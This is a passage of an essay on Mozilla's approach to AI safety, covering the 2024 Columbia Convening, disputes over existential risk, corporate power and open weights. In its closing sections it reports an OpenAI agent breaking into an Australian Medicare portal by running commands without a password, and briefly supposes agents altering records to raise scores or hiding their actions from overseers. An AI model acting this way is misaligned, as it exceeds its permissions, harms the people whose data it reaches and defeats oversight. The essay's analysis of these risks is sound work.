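Outside the festival, Mozilla has dealt with AI safety much more directly. On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 people to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. They timed it for the eve of a meeting of the world's government AI safety institutes. The French government co-sponsored the event as part of the preparations for its AI summit in February 2025. Participants spent the day in discussions that started from a 40-page briefing, which a working group had written over six weeks.

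The proceedings came out in June 2025. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, set out five priorities for research:

- ways for the communities most affected by AI to influence what counts as safe
- filters for harmful content that keep working as models change
- shared safety tools for people who build with open models
- safeguards for AI agents
- broader lists of the harms that AI can cause

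The work on agents came closest to the safety community's concerns. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), participants discussed agents that choose a babysitter or book a holiday. They worried that an agent might leak private information, waste money or pursue the wrong objective. An agent trying to keep costs down could hire an unvetted babysitter. A filter for harmful text wouldn't catch this, because each message the agent sends may look harmless. Participants wanted rules for when an agent must stop and ask a human, and better ways for it to find out what its user wants.

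François and colleagues define safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment. They think a safety standard has to specify whom it protects, because no system is safe in the abstract. They compare AI to cars, since a larger car may appeal to its buyers while putting pedestrians in more danger. They also count military uses of AI, including targeting systems used in Gaza, as a safety problem.

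Their practical work was narrower and concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They covered child abuse material and other harmful content, bias, breaches of privacy, and simple attacks on models. They left skilled attackers and AI's effects on work for later research. Loss of human control was not among their risk categories. So even Mozilla's meeting on AI safety dealt mainly with the problems of people building products with current models.

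The guest list was more mixed than the agenda. It included David Krueger, of the University of Montreal and the Mila research institute, who had co-written a paper on goal misgeneralisation that François and colleagues cite as an example of alignment research. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. Abeba Birhane also attended, and the proceedings cite her study of racial classification in models trained on ever larger datasets. Other guests came from Google DeepMind, Meta and the US government's AI Safety Institute.

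Several of these people also went to MozFest in 2025. Birhane gave her talk on the military contracts of technology companies. Alix Dunn, who had facilitated the convening, moderated three panels, which Computer Says Maybe describes as being about data centres, the economics of scale and military AI. Audrey Tang, who had been in the convening's working group and co-wrote the proceedings, is the clearest example of a speaker active in both settings. But at MozFest, Tang debated how governments should regulate new technology in general, with Francesca Bria and Julie Brill. Krueger's name doesn't appear in the available MozFest programmes.

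The two events find their speakers differently, which may explain some of this. Mozilla and Columbia chose the guests in San Francisco themselves, whereas much of MozFest depends on who sends in a proposal, and safety researchers may not apply. But this can't explain the debates, because outsiders couldn't propose one in 2025. The available descriptions cover six debates, including Ruha Benjamin's opening conversation. The others were about creativity, privacy, regulation, Indigenous and youth-led ways of thinking, and whether companies need to grow. The organisers could have used one of these slots for the risks of advanced AI, and they already knew researchers who could have filled it.

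## Why do present harms and openness come first, and do the reasons hold?

People in and around Mozilla give three main reasons for putting other issues ahead of the risks of advanced AI. The first is that talk of AGI is speculation and distracts from the harm AI does now, as the "deep hype" talk at MozFest 2025 suggested. The second is that the main danger is the power of a few companies. The third is that openness makes AI safer, so governments shouldn't restrict open models out of fear.

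Mozilla itself has argued for the last two. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, argues for the first at length in a position paper. It belongs to the same civil society circles as many MozFest speakers but doesn't speak for the festival.

### Is AGI a distraction?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. They object to giving AGI most of the attention and blame longtermism and effective altruism for encouraging this.

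They begin with technological determinism, the assumption that technology will develop in a certain way whatever people decide. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is confident the company knows how to build AGI. Like Belsunces Gonçalves at MozFest, Loi and colleagues worry that people who accept this assumption will stop asking what kind of AI they want and who should build it.

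This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it fits the safety community less well. The paper's example of pessimistic determinism is a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down AI development. Someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have no reason to ask for that. Many forecasts that AGI will come soon are conditional on nobody stopping it.

Loi and colleagues also object to how longtermists calculate. When longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, preventing extinction outweighs anything that affects only people alive today, including their human rights. Loi and colleagues call this false precision. The odds of an AI catastrophe come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked by repeated trials, as the odds of a coin toss can.

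Their last objection is that the calculation only looks neutral. It looks neutral because everyone agrees that extinction would be bad and deaths are easy to count, but it tends to leave out dignity and justice, which are much harder to count. On a rights-based view, benefits to other people can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Loi and colleagues conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermist methods dominate.

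### The case without longtermism

These objections work best against people who rest their case on the far future. But concern about extinction doesn't need that premise. Take the same 1%, and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

Eighty million deaths would be about equal to the population of Germany, and the figure excludes anyone not yet born. Counting only living people also partly answers the objection about rights, because killing them violates their rights. And since the number is finite, it doesn't automatically override every present harm.

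That sum depends on the assumed 1% chance, though. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5%, given human-level AI. That figure would give 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of one in a million would give 8,000. Loi and colleagues are right that no record of past cases can settle which probability is closer to the truth.

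Still, a government that declines to put a number on the risk has to decide how much to spend on it. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk, or its own ability to reduce it, were close to zero. The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to critics who wanted to set existential risk aside, sums up the usual principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

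A bigger gap in the argument is that 80 million expected deaths don't show which work would help. That depends on how much a project changes the risk. A research programme that lowered it from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, while one that mainly helped companies build stronger systems sooner could do harm.

Work other than technical alignment research could also help. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate against existential threats. They admit that this needs more research, but if they are right, some of the work presented at MozFest would reduce existential risk, and the expected-deaths calculation would count in its favour.

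### What frightening headlines do

Hoes and Gilardi partly tested whether existential risk distracts people. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

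Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group of the third experiment, people rated these immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

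In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a margin of error from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

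Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public said after reading a few headlines, while Loi and colleagues are mostly worried about funding and political attention. A minister with only an hour for AI has to choose between concerns that a member of the public can hold at once. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

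Two governments approached AI risk differently in the same week in 2023. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) criticised Britain's AI Safety Summit for starting from existential risk, but praised an executive order by President Biden for dealing with present harms while also exploring longer-term ones. The two fields may compete less for money than critics fear if, as Leclerc argues, they mostly have different donors.

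Campaigners have a more practical reason to concentrate on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. This is a good reason for an activist festival to choose its themes carefully, but it is not evidence about how large the risks are.

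### Who controls the companies?

Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, made the argument about corporate power in an interview, *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI* (Matsakis, 2023). He said the imbalance between people's interests and those of the platforms was a much bigger worry than "god-like AI". He expected AI systems to be powerful, but said the immediate concern was that a few companies controlled them. In *meet the open source 'rebel alliance' that could break Big Tech's grip*, Surman (2026) calls questions about safety understandable but still puts control of the infrastructure behind AI first.

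Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for the harm it does now. The heads of several AI companies signed a public statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then went on building more powerful models.

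This argument is weak because it leaves out the cost of prevention. A company can warn about extinction for free, but delaying a product or letting outsiders test it costs money. Parts of the safety community have asked governments to impose these costs. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, urged the Australian government to address AI risks in its cyber security strategy.

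Critics have a stronger case when they say that companies control the evidence about safety. After a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI gave outside investigators access. US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter that OpenAI had hand-picked the investigators, supervised them and given them six days. They couldn't see all of the models' output and could only look at the period from 26 June to 13 July. Safety researchers need better access as much as ethics researchers do.

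Surman's argument depends on companies being able to control their systems. If they can, it makes sense to ask first who controls the companies. But if a system sometimes does things its makers don't want, giving it to a cooperative or a city council won't solve the problem. Mozilla's remedy could even make the problem worse. In 2023 Mozilla called competition "an antidote" to concentrated power, but many safety researchers fear that competing companies will skip tests to get ahead.

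The two concerns conflict most over licensing. A government that licensed powerful models could block a dangerous one. But a large company can afford lawyers and months of testing much more easily than a small open-source project, so licences could protect the companies that Mozilla wants to weaken. Mozilla quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warned that licensing would increase concentration and might worsen the risks. Both sides can more easily support mandatory incident reports and independent audits, especially if these apply only to the most capable models.

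### Does openness make AI safer?

In the week of the British summit, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a letter in favour of openness that eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. Abeba Birhane, Audrey Tang and Nabiha Syed signed it, as did people from Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who stood to gain commercially from open models.

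The signatories admitted that criminals could abuse open models and careless developers could misuse them, but said the same was true of closed models. They thought openness would let independent researchers study the risks, help regulators monitor large systems, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They called it naive, and possibly dangerous, to think that tight corporate control was the only way to protect society. In a blog post a week later, Mozilla complained that some people were using fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI.

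Mozilla still holds this view. Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age* (2025) describes Mozilla's aim as promoting decentralised, open-source systems "cautiously". In its 2025/26 annual report, Mozilla accuses large technology companies of racing to lock AI down. It has also done some work on the risks of open models through the 2024 Columbia Convening, which looked for safety tools that users of those models could share.

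The main objection to openness is that nobody can recall a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, once they are public. Suppose a company discovers that its model is good at breaking into hospital computers. The company can block those requests, ban users or withdraw the model if people can only use it through the company's website, but if anyone can download the weights, copies will remain on thousands of computers. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

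So open and closed models can both be abused, as the joint statement says, but the possible responses to that abuse differ. The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. When volunteers find a bug in an open-source browser, its developers fix it and users install the update, but a criminal with a dangerous model has no reason to install an update that makes it safer.

Two developments in 2026 make this objection more serious, although neither involves serious harm from an open-weight model. The first is that open models have been catching up, with Mozilla reporting that the average performance gap between the best of them and proprietary systems such as Claude and ChatGPT had narrowed to 3%. This is good news for Mozilla because it gives people a real alternative to the large companies. But such a small gap also suggests that when a closed model gains a dangerous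 skill, a downloadable one may soon gain it too.

The second is that AI has become good at finding security flaws. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Australian government took down several websites and urgently patched them after security researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. AI's skill at this also helps Mozilla's case, since defenders with good models can find the flaws first. But defenders need time to fix them, and a new open-weight model becomes available to attackers and defenders on the same day.

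A company can be open about a model without releasing its weights, by publishing test results and incident reports and giving researchers access. That provides much of the scrutiny the joint statement asked for, but it doesn't give small companies something to build on or let people run a model without depending on its maker. Open weights matter a lot for those purposes, so the case for releasing them is strong when a model adds little to what attackers can already do. The case gets weaker as models become more capable, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

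### The Medicare breach

All three reasons apply to an incident on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal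 information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, to email Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

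MozFest speakers regularly ask many of the questions this raises. Australians had no say in whether a foreign company could test its agents on the open internet, and the company decided when to tell them what had happened. This is concentrated power over public data, and it resembles the secrecy about data centres in Mexico and Uruguay.

The breach is also an example of the alignment problem. According to the published account, nobody had told the agent to attack a government website. It had a legitimate task, ran into a barrier and found an unauthorised way around it, much as the hiring system in the earlier example might alter personnel records to improve its score. The portal's weak security doesn't change that, though it means a human hacker might have got in just as easily.

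This one break-in makes it much harder to dismiss all talk of misaligned AI as speculation, but it doesn't show that AI will escape human control or whether the risk of extinction is 1% or one in a million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its direct effects were minor, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had set up lasting access.

The breach also weakens the case for sorting AI risks into present and future ones, because it was a present harm with a cause that people used to associate with future systems. Privacy law addresses whether Services Australia protected its data properly and whether OpenAI had permission to access it. It is less useful for explaining why the agent ignored the lack of permission, or for preventing another breach.

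The Australian government's response covers both sides. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes another recommendation, to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour". That would put a term from alignment research into the kind of accountability rule that AlgorithmWatch and Mozilla want.

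The breach is awkward for both sides of the dispute over openness. Keeping the model closed didn't prevent it, and outsiders couldn't investigate an incident they didn't know about. But the agent lacked the usual safeguards, which anyone can remove from an open-weight model. OpenAI could at least change how it ran its own agent.

Reporting rules are also limited, because a company can only report what it has noticed. OpenAI took almost two months to find this breach, even though it had records of what the agent did and the agent isn't known to have hidden anything. A more capable agent might hide what it did, and then neither the regulator nor the people whose data it took would hear about the breach.
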